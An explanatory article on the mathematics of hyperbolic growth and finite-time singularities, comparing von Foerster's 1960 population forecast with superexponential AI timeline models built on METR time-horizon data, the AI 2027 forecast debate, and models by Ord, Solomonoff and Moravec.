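# Hyperbolic growth and finite-time singularities as precedents for superexponential AI forecasts

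## What is hyperbolic growth?

Hyperbolic growth speeds up so steeply as the growing quantity gets larger that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Researchers have fitted such curves to the history of world population and of gross world product, the total economic output of the world in a year. Some recent forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence use the same mathematics. The most famous date comes from a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated world population to infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), one of the news reports that marked the occasion, mistakenly called the model exponential. An exponential model could not have produced the date, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time.

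### From exponential to hyperbolic

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. In exponential growth the doubling time is constant, so going from one million to two million takes exactly as long as going from one to two. The rule behind it is

dN/dt = cN

where N is the size of the quantity, dN/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and c is a fixed growth rate. Twice as many people have twice as many children, and the percentage gain per year stays the same. The doubling time works out at about 0.69/c, or 69 years for growth of 1% a year. Thomas Malthus assumed growth of this kind for human population in 1798. The Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst later added a ceiling, which turns the curve into a logistic: it starts out like an exponential and then flattens, as ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) recounts.

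Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking, whether or not the curve ever reaches infinity. The simplest way to get there is to let the growth rate rise with the size of the quantity itself:

dN/dt = cN^(1+ε)

Dividing both sides by N gives a percentage growth rate of cN^ε, compared with c for exponential growth. The feedback exponent, ε, sets how strongly this rate depends on N. When ε = 0, growth is exponential. When ε = 1, each doubling of N doubles the percentage growth rate, and when ε = 0.5, each doubling multiplies it by about 1.4.

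A real quantity can grow this way only if some mechanism drives it. The 1960 paper proposed one for population. As *End of the world in 2026?*, a short online derivation of the model, explains it, people cooperate and become more productive, so the available resources grow along with the number of people. More people then means better conditions for each person, and the population grows faster.

For any positive ε the solution of the equation is

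N = K/(t0 - t)^(1/ε)

where t is the present date, t0 is a fixed later date, and K is a constant that depends on c and ε. As t approaches t0 the bottom of the fraction goes to zero and N goes to infinity. That point is a finite-time singularity, a point in finite time at which a model's value becomes infinite and the model stops describing anything. The calendar date on which it falls is the blow-up date.

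The equation implies a date at which N becomes infinite, which is easiest to see from the reciprocal, 1/N. When ε = 1, the equation means that 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year. It therefore reaches zero after a finite time, and at that point N is infinite. For other positive values of ε, the same is true of 1/N^ε, which falls by εc a year.

From a starting size N0, the curve blows up after a time of 1/(εcN0^ε). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the starting point for a study of self-accelerating AI research. Because cN0^ε is the initial growth rate, the wait is 1/(ε × initial growth rate). A quantity that grows at 1% a year today will blow up in 100 years if ε = 1, 200 years if ε = 0.5 and 1,000 years if ε = 0.1. The wait grows without limit as ε approaches zero, and at ε = 0 the curve never blows up.

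Strictly defined, hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's size. Some other superexponential curves stay finite at every date.

Authors use the letter r for two different quantities. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, writes the equation with a single exponent r, which equals 1 + ε. Much of the economics-inspired work on AI uses r for the returns to research effort, a ratio that compares the gains from extra research labour with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Both have their threshold at 1, so they are easy to confuse. With the estimates that Li and colleagues borrow for illustration, Ord's r would be 1.39 and the returns to research effort would be 1.386. The two values are close because one of the other parameters is close to 1.

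### A quantity with 100 years left

With ε = 1, a starting size of 1 and a blow-up date 100 years away, the formula becomes N = 100/(100 - t), where t is the number of years from the start. The quantity reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 years and 8 after 87.5 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within the 100 years.

Now set beside it an exponential that also starts at 1 and also takes 50 years over its first doubling.

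| Year | Years left | Hyperbola | Its growth rate per year | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 75 | 25 | 4 | 4% | 2.8 |
| 87.5 | 12.5 | 8 | 8% | 3.4 |
| 93.75 | 6.25 | 16 | 16% | 3.7 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 100% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0 | no value | no value | 4 |

For the first 50 years, the two curves stay within about 6% of each other. The hyperbola runs behind because it starts with a lower growth rate, and it catches up at year 50. The curves then diverge quickly. One day before year 100, the hyperbola is at about 36,500, while the exponential is just under 4.

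The growth rate in the example is always one divided by the years left, which is true only when ε = 1. Each doubling therefore takes half the remaining time. ThatsMaths describes world population in the second millennium as following this pattern, with each doubling taking half as long as the previous one. The actual record fits this description only approximately. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, dates properly hyperbolic growth only from about 1700.

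"Doubling time" can mean two things for a superexponential curve, and the difference can move a forecast by months. The quantity here starts out growing at 1% a year. An exponential at that rate doubles in 69 years, but the hyperbola doubles in 50 because its growth rate rises along the way. Its "current doubling time" may therefore mean the 69 years implied by today's growth rate or the 50 years the doubling will take. Li and colleagues work through a case with ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the 4.5 months describe the current growth rate, the curve blows up after 16.65 months. If they describe the time the quantity takes to double, it blows up after 19 months. From here on, doubling time means the time a quantity takes to double.

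### What a singularity in a model means

If a population model predicts an infinite number of people on a certain day, it must be wrong about that day and about some period before it, when the predicted population is finite but still impossibly large. The singularity therefore gives only a latest date by which the growth law must have stopped holding. It doesn't determine when that will happen or what will replace the law.

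Researchers who work with these equations generally expect them to stop matching reality at some point before the predicted date of the singularity, according to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ord is not sure whether anyone in the field believes that the modelled quantity will really become infinite. He compares this view with the way physicists treat singularities in their own models, as signs that some process missing from the equations must take over. The 2026 policy paper whose model Li and colleagues build on likewise treats its "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down. Some press coverage of the 1960 paper also took this view. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) described the paper's predicted date as the point at which the equation would stop producing meaningful results.

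Ord argues that an impossible endpoint doesn't make a model worthless, and the argument seems sound as far as it goes. An exponential also gives absurd values if it runs for long enough, yet biologists still use it for the early growth of a bacterial colony. The test is whether the curve fits better than equally simple rivals over some useful range. A hyperbola can cover a very large range of sizes in a short time. In the 100-year example, a hard ceiling at 10 would stop the curve at year 90 and a ceiling at 1,000 would stop it at year 99.9, so raising the ceiling a hundredfold would delay the stop by less than ten years.

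By the same arithmetic, someone who trusts the curve and expects a high ceiling will expect almost all of the change to come at the very end, and to see very little of it before then.

A mathematical singularity has little to do with "the singularity" of popular writing, which usually means a turning point in history when machines far surpass human beings. According to Ord, futurists took over the mathematical word for various pivotal moments in technology, "often with an almost mystical undertone". Either can occur without the other. The 1960 population curve has a mathematical singularity but doesn't involve thinking machines. AI could also upend society without a singularity in the equations. In Ord's example, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into every year without changing the shape of the curve.

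### Why AI forecasters watch a doubling time

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model takes, which is often several times less.

The research organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about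 4 minutes. The 2025 paper put the best models of its day, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes.

An exponential is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, and the original METR data lie close to one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, notes that METR's straight-line fit had an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. METR also fitted a hyperbola to the data for models released up to March 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the exponential fitted much better.

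Later figures leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's updated estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The doubling time has apparently fallen, but both samples include the later models, and the drop could reflect either a doubling time that keeps shrinking, which would be superexponential growth, or a single switch to a faster exponential. The newest models are also the hardest to measure, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

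There is a theoretical reason to suspect continued shrinking, similar to the one proposed for population. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems add to the AI research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Progress would accelerate as long as the growth in research labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed.

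Ten doublings raise a time horizon from one hour to about 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year. They take about 5.4 years if each lasts 196 days, but about 3.5 years if the first lasts 196 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its original model on METR's measurements and used it to predict when an AI would be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The date such a forecast gives depends on what it assumes about the doubling time.

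Unlike an infinite population, an infinite time horizon may be possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that it would only mean that a system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, at any length. Such a system might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Time horizon could therefore in principle become infinite on the predicted date without anything physical becoming infinite, though the growth law may stop holding long before then.

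The growth laws behind the population and output forecasts also had a plausible feedback loop, and years of data seemed to support them. This raises the question, for AI forecasts made in the same way, of how much a blow-up date reveals about what is growing and how much of it comes from the choice of curve.

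## Why does a steadily shrinking doubling time always yield a date?

If every doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The blow-up date then depends on the length of the first doubling and the percentage, but not on the quantity's starting size.

### Adding up the doublings

Write T0 for the length of the first doubling and α for the shrink rate. The second doubling takes (1 - α)T0, the third takes (1 - α)²T0, and so on. With T0 = 4.5 months and α = 10%, the first four doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months. The total time for all of them, S, is

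S = T0 + (1 - α)T0 + (1 - α)²T0 + (1 - α)³T0 + ...

Multiplying both sides by 1 - α moves every term on the right one place along:

(1 - α)S = (1 - α)T0 + (1 - α)²T0 + (1 - α)³T0 + ...

This is the original sum without its first term. Subtracting it from the original leaves αS = T0, and therefore

S = T0/α

In the example the total is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months.

The subtraction only works if the sum is finite to begin with. (Applied to doublings that each take 10% longer than the last, it would give a total of minus 45 months.) To check, stop after n doublings. The time elapsed is then

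T0(1 - (1 - α)^n)/α

For any α between 0 and 1, the term (1 - α)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the elapsed time approaches T0/α but never passes it.

Each doubling uses up the same fraction, α, of the time that remains. If α is a tenth and 45 months remain, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and leaves 40.5. The second takes 4.05 months and leaves 36.45. The time left is always ten times the length of the next doubling, so another doubling always fits. The first 22 doublings use up 90% of the 45 months, and the first 44 use up 99%.

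Both sides of a dispute over the AI 2027 timelines forecast agree on this result. The critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, derived it in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the same sum, with d in place of 1 - α.

### The same curve as the power law

A fixed shrink rate is the power law of hyperbolic growth in another form. That law was N = K/(t0 - t)^(1/ε), where t0 - t is the time left before the blow-up date. For N to double, the time left has to fall to 2^(-ε) of what it was. This fraction is the same at every doubling, so the doubling times shrink by a constant fraction too. Matching the two descriptions gives

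1 - α = 2^(-ε), or ε = -log2(1 - α)

where log2 is the logarithm to base 2. A shrink rate of 10% corresponds to a feedback exponent of about 0.15. A shrink rate of 50% corresponds to ε = 1, as in the earlier 100-year example, where the first doubling took 50 years and 50/0.5 is indeed 100. The conversion also reproduces the 19 months that Li and colleagues' case gives: ε = 0.39 means a shrink rate of about 23.7%, and 4.5/0.237 is 19.

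Written in terms of α and the starting size N0, the curve is

N = N0/(1 - αt/T0)^(1/ε)

The bracket reaches zero at t = T0/α and is negative from then on. For 2030, which lies beyond the blow-up date in the forecast under dispute, titotal got a time horizon that was a complex number. (Strictly, the shrinking-doublings rule fixes N only at the end of each doubling, and the power law is a smooth curve through those points.)

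The quantity 1/ε is the number of doublings needed to cut the doubling time in half. At ε = 1, one doubling is enough. With a 10% shrink rate, it takes about 6.6 doublings, which is a 96-fold increase in N. By that measure the feedback is much weaker than in the 100-year example, but the blow-up date is less than four years away because the first doubling is so short.

### From 15 minutes to ten work-years

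The values of 4.5 months and 10% come from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when an AI will match a leading AI company's best engineer at any coding task while working much faster and more cheaply. It starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forecast uses working time, with 2,000 hours in a work-year and about 167 in a work-month.

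Growing from 15 minutes to one work-month is a 668-fold increase, or 9.4 doublings. By the formula for n doublings, this takes 45 × (1 - 0.37), or about 28 months. Ten work-years is 80,000 times the starting value, or 16.3 doublings, which take 45 × (1 - 0.18), or about 37 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same increases would take about 42 and 73 months.

| Start | Target | Doublings needed | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
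|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | One work-month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 28 | 42 |
| 15 minutes | Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 37 | 73 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 52.1 | 45 | 234 |
| Any | Infinity | No limit | 45 | Never |

A start of 15 nanoseconds is absurd, but it shows how little the starting level matters when the doubling time shrinks. It is 60 billion times lower than 15 minutes, which adds almost 36 doublings. Those doublings take another 161 months (more than 13 years) on the exponential, but only 8 months on the shrinking-doubling curve. In titotal's illustration, even a system that started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years would still arrive before the end of 2029 on that curve.

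The target has just as little effect on the date. Jurkovic's median estimate of the time horizon such a coder would need was 1.5 work-months, and Lifland's was ten work-years, 80 times as long. The curve with shrinking doublings reaches those two targets less than 8 months apart, while the exponential reaches them 28 months apart. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. The curve with shrinking doublings reaches every target in that range between months 28 and 41, compared with months 42 to 104 for the exponential.

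If T0 stays fixed, a lower start or a higher target changes the date little because it adds doublings at the end of the series, where they are shortest. Raising the target from ten work-years to 20 delays the date by only 25 days. On the exponential curve, the same change delays it by 4.5 months, as does any other doubling of the target.

The start and target have little effect on the arrival date only if the shrink rate is large enough to shorten the doubling time substantially before the curve reaches the target. With α = 1%, the doubling time has fallen only from 4.5 months to 3.8 after 16.3 doublings. The curve is still close to an exponential at that point, so the start and target matter nearly as much as they would on one. The blow-up date, T0/α, doesn't depend on either at any shrink rate.

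### What moves the date

Changing α or T0 has a much larger effect. The table below keeps the 15-minute start and changes these two values one at a time.

| First doubling (months) | Shrink rate α | Feedback exponent ε | Ten work-years reached (months) | Blow-up (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 10% | 0.15 | 37 | 45 |
| 4.5 | 5% | 0.07 | 51 | 90 |
| 4.5 | 15% | 0.23 | 28 | 30 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.15 | 57 | 70 |
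| 4.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 68 | 450 |
| 4.5 | 0% | 0 | 73 | Never |

T0 multiplies every term of the series, so if the first doubling really takes 20% longer than assumed, every later date on the curve is 20% further away. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between METR's estimates of about 7 months for 2019–2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward. At a 10% shrink rate, the blow-up comes after 70 months with the longer estimate and 35 months with the shorter one. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, gives blow-up dates from 25 to 90 months away.

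Because the shrink rate α is in the denominator, each percentage point of change shifts the date more when α is small. Lowering α from 10% to 5% delays the blow-up by 45 months, but raising it from 10% to 15% brings it forward by only 15.

α is also the harder of the two values to measure. In the example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the second takes 4.05, a difference of about two weeks. If the second had taken that much longer, the estimate of α from these two doublings would be zero and no blow-up date would follow. A longer record helps, but the effect is still small compared with the gaps between AI model releases.

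Later revisions to the example's own inputs show how quickly modest changes add up. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had moved to a median shrink rate of about 8% and a doubling time of 5.5 to 6 months. The new shrink rate alone takes the blow-up from 45 months to 56. Together the two changes put it at 69 to 75 months, a delay of at least two years. When titotal instead fitted both values to METR's data, they came out at 8.38% and 4.6 months, which gives 55 months. (This arithmetic treats the shrink rate as applying to calendar time. The forecasters apply it to growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the software.)

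### Does a worse starting point really make no difference?

If only the starting level changes, an AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts at 15 minutes, which seems wrong. The AI Futures Project answers that anyone who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling, because its forecasters think the doubling time is tied to how capable the AI is. On that view, a system that has yet to reach 15 minutes is further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower. The whole curve should therefore move to a later date, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the time horizon reaches 15 minutes.

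Their adjustment makes a large difference. If the start is 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the extra doubling comes at the beginning of the series and takes 4.5/0.9, or 5 months, so the blow-up moves from 45 months to 50. From 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years and the blow-up would be about 163 years away.

In the general equation, the wait can be written as 1/(εcN0^ε) or, equivalently, as 1/(ε × initial growth rate). Lowering N0 therefore gives a later date if we hold the constant c fixed, but doesn't change the date if we hold the initial growth rate fixed.

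Whether a lower starting level should move the blow-up date depends on why the level is lower. METR's figures might overstate every task length by a factor of two, for example because the people it hired were slow. Correcting this would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling times unchanged. The blow-up date should then stay the same, because it can't depend on whether time horizons are measured in minutes or half-minutes. If AI at the starting date is less capable than the forecaster thought, and the growth law ties the speed of growth to capability, the date should move.

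The forecasters' reply therefore seems right about how to use the curve consistently, but the original observation still holds. In practice, a forecaster estimates the starting level and the doubling time separately and enters both into the model. An error in the level alone has almost no effect on the output. Even after the recommended adjustment, which lengthens T0, the curve still blows up at T0/α.

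### When no date follows

Only the assumption that α is constant and above zero guarantees a date. At α = 0, each doubling takes 4.5 months, and the total time grows without limit. If α is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential. With α = -10%, a horizon of 15 minutes takes about 168 months to reach ten work-years. The horizon keeps rising after that but stays finite.

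A forecast without a blow-up can still give a date for reaching a finite target. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes no superexponential growth in the time horizon, to be conservative, and still forecasts near-complete automation of AI research within a few years. Unlike the date of a blow-up, the date when an exponential reaches its target depends fully on where it starts and how far it has to go.

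A constant shrink rate is a strong assumption, even for people who expect doublings to get easier. Lifland tested it by estimating how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. The AI Futures Project reports that comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied a shrink rate of about 7%. Comparing the jump from one to four weeks with the jump from one to four years implied about 30%. He called these rough intuitions, and the group kept a constant rate because it had found no better function that was comparably simple. A rising shrink rate would still give a finite date, but a rate that fades towards zero may not.

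Forecasters who are unsure whether α is positive can give each possibility a probability. Lifland put 45% on doublings that each take 10% less time, 45% on a constant doubling time and 10% on doublings that each take 10% more. With T0 fixed at 4.5 months, those cases reach the target of ten work-years after 37, 73 and 168 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, they reach it after 45, 234 and about 6,400 months, which is a delay of 8 months in the first case, about 13 years in the second and about 520 years in the third.

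A model that mixes these cases therefore produces a cluster of early dates and a long tail. In the first version of Lifland's simulation, which also included uncertainty about T0 and about how much AI might speed up AI research, the most likely year for the superhuman coder was 2026, the median was August 2027, and the 80% interval ran to 2039. According to titotal, a Reddit user reran the simulation with a 15-nanosecond start, and the peak was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The peak stayed there mostly because the superexponential cases have a fixed date built in, so its stability shouldn't be mistaken for robustness.

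The choice between a shrinking and a constant doubling time can affect the forecast more than any measured input. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with every other input at its median, the original model gave January 2027 for shrinking doubling times and September 2028 for constant ones. The gap is only 20 months because the speed-up in AI research brings both dates forward. In the group's newer model, with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's preferred settings, switching to a constant doubling time delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

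The median of such a mixture can also jump. In the simple version with T0 fixed, the superexponential case gives month 37 and has a probability of 45%, which is less than half, so the median is month 73. Raising that probability to 55% would move the median to month 37. Uncertainty about T0 makes the change more gradual, but the median still depends on the probability assigned to the superexponential case.

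The blow-up date has a long tail even if the forecaster is certain that α is positive but unsure of its size. If α is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20%, and T0 is still 4.5 months, the blow-up has a 50% chance of coming between months 22.5 and 45 and a 10% chance of coming after month 225, with no latest possible date. The median is 45 months, the same as if α were known to be 10%, but the average is infinite. This may help explain why Lifland's median moved by only about a month when he made the shrink rate uncertain in May 2025.

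## Does all faster-than-exponential growth reach infinity at a finite date?

No, a quantity's doubling time can shrink towards zero while the quantity stays finite at every date. The AI 2027 example reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If that percentage instead keeps falling, the doublings may take infinite time in total.

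### The blow-up condition

Suppose that the growth of some quantity A depends only on its current size:

dA/dt = f(A)

The power law cA^(1+ε) is one possible f among many. At size A, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. Adding up those times from the starting size A0 all the way to infinity gives the total wait:

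t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A = A0 to A = ∞

If the integral is finite, the curve has a singularity after time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026. He also requires f to stay positive throughout, because growth would otherwise stall.

With f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A0, so a quantity that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one unit of time. With f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm, the time to reach size A is log(log A) - log(log A0). This rises extremely slowly as A increases, but it has no upper limit, so the curve never gets to infinity. The growth is still superexponential, since the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising. For any A0 above 1, the solution is

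A = A0^(e^t)

This is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The table below compares three quantities that all start at 2 and take one year to double for the first time. The hyperbola has ε = 1.

| Time taken (years) | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second doubling | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Third doubling | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
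| Tenth doubling | 1 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| First ten doublings together | 10 | 3.46 | 1.998 |
| First 1,000 doublings together | 1,000 | 9.97 | Just under 2 |
| All doublings together | No limit | No limit | 2 |

The double exponential squares itself every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After ten years it has 309 digits but is still finite. Its second doubling takes 42% less time than its first, and its third takes 29% less than its second, but its hundredth takes only 1% less than its ninety-ninth.

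Few simple formulas fall between exponential growth and growth with a singularity. Even A(log A)² produces a singularity, though the curve isn't hyperbolic because its growth rate rises as a power of log A rather than of A. Ord thinks A log A, which does fall in between, is plausible if the two factors have different origins. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that duplicated effort, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow range. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred A log A because it avoids infinity, which he found hard to reconcile with a finite world.

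Past growth may not reveal which growth law will apply later. In Kendiukhov's (2020) *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, human engineers of fixed ability improve AI, whose level doubles every 18 months. Once AI reaches human level, which he puts at 100 times its present level for illustration, it takes over the engineering. If its growth rate is then proportional to its level (the A² law), its level becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. If its growth rate is instead proportional to the logarithm of its level, it never becomes infinite, and after those 2.2 years it would have reached only about three times human level, assuming the same growth rate at the takeover. Both versions follow the same exponential before the takeover. Kendiukhov suggests that a gradual takeover might show early signs of the later law.

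### Feedback in rounds

In all these equations, an improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, as Ord points out, an AI system has to help build a better one before that successor can contribute. He calls the time for one pass around this loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker has a generation time of about a tenth of a second, so the feedback seems continuous. For AI systems that help design their successors, the generation time may be months or years.

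If the generation time is fixed, growth cannot produce a singularity, however large the growth per round, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Under the A² law with one-year rounds, each year adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. In the continuous version, A would become infinite at the end of the first year, when the version with rounds has reached 2.

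The same numbers show why a doubling time that shrinks to zero isn't enough for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. If we spread the growth evenly over each round, the doubling times in the five rounds are 12, 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. The doubling time roughly halves every round, but the number of doublings per round roughly doubles, from 1 in the first round to 10.8 in the fifth, so each round still takes a year. The earlier formula for the blow-up date, T0/α, applies only if the doubling time falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling. Here, each halving takes more doublings than the one before.

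A rising percentage growth rate doesn't prove there is a blow-up date either. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and 3 trillion times after two, but it is finite at every date.

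A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- A grows without bound over those rounds.

A singularity requires both that the rounds take a finite total time and that A grow without limit, however strongly one of these conditions is met. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity occurs even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

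For most of that century, though, the curve with the singularity is far smaller than the one without. If both start at 1, the curve without a singularity passes 10^600 in just over two years, while the other is still below 500 a year before its blow-up date. We can therefore infer very little from the presence or absence of a singularity about how large the quantity will be at any earlier date.

The result also holds in continuous time. Suppose A grows continuously at a rate that depends on its level a fixed time T earlier. Its growth over the next interval of length T then depends only on past levels, which are all finite. A is therefore still finite at the end of that interval, and the same reasoning applies to each interval after it.

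The proof assumes that each round adds a finite amount. A time horizon could violate this assumption, because it would jump to infinity in the round that made a system perfectly reliable, even though the system's success rate would only have risen to 100%. Ord compares such cases to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

### Solomonoff's accelerating computers

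Ord illustrates shrinking rounds with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. Because they run on the computers they improve, they then work twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years. Each round is one doubling, so this is the earlier sum of doubling times with T0 = 2 years and α = 50%.

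The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was continuous. It assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years and that the halving time would halve once AI had doubled the size of the research community. A fixed annual budget keeps adding machines to that community. If one year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human research community at the starting price, the community becomes infinite in less than 5 years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes about 11 years.

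Solomonoff's guess at hardware costs implied that the process could start in about 2025 if the software was ready, which would put the infinity at about 2036. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years was very likely.

We can now suppose that every round in the simplified version takes at least three months, perhaps because the new chips take that long to make.

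| Round | Computer speed after it | Length without a floor (months) | Finished at month | Length with a floor (months) | Finished at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.05 | 47.95 | 3 | 63 |

At the end of year 4, when the version without a floor reaches infinity, the version with a floor has completed only five doublings, a 32-fold increase. From the fourth doubling on, each one takes three months, so the growth is exponential. Computer speed still grows 16-fold a year, and by year 10 it is more than 500 million times its starting value.

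Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential because each round multiplies the speed by the same factor. Growth would become linear if each round added a fixed amount instead, and would stay superexponential if the factor kept rising. In all three cases, the floor prevents growth from reaching infinity at a finite date.

Ord thinks some kind of floor is very likely. Some loops in AI research take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Better training methods take months, and changes to the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, so he expects them to run out of gains unless the slower ones advance too. In one path he considers plausible, growth starts as exponential at human speed, becomes superexponential for a period, settles into a faster exponential,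 and then levels off.

This is a judgement about engineering, and the mathematics doesn't determine how low the floor would be. With a floor of one day, growth in the simplified Solomonoff model would follow its original schedule for ten doublings. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

### How fast must the rounds shorten?

Solomonoff's rounds shorten much faster than a singularity requires. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, looked for the smallest speed-up that would produce one when machines design their successors. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the total time grows without limit, though after a million rounds it is only about 14 times the length of the first. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many rounds take about 1.64 times as long as the first. Ord reports that the threshold is a speed-up just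 greater than n × log n × log(log n) and so on.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computer speed, V, rises exponentially with knowledge. If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V², and V reaches infinity at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec recalled being surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

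### Discrete models of population and history

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, had independently found that discrete steps can remove a singularity. They treat growth and innovation as the result of combining existing things. In their population model, growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, so the continuous version is a hyperbola with ε = 1. The discrete version, which updates the population once a year, stays finite at every date. They conclude that the singularity comes from treating a discrete process as continuous.

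Removing the infinity doesn't make the forecast believable. The fit to population data for the years 1000 to 2020 reaches infinity in about 2084. With the same parameters, the version calculated in yearly steps gives about 175 billion people in 2084 and passes a quadrillion by 2091.

Bellina and colleagues also study 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, that come at ever shorter intervals. Their continuous fit blows up in about 2058, give or take 18 years. Their discrete calculation puts the next two milestones at about 2045 and 2065. They call the 2065 date purely speculative, but present it to illustrate that the concept of a singularity doesn't apply to the discrete model.

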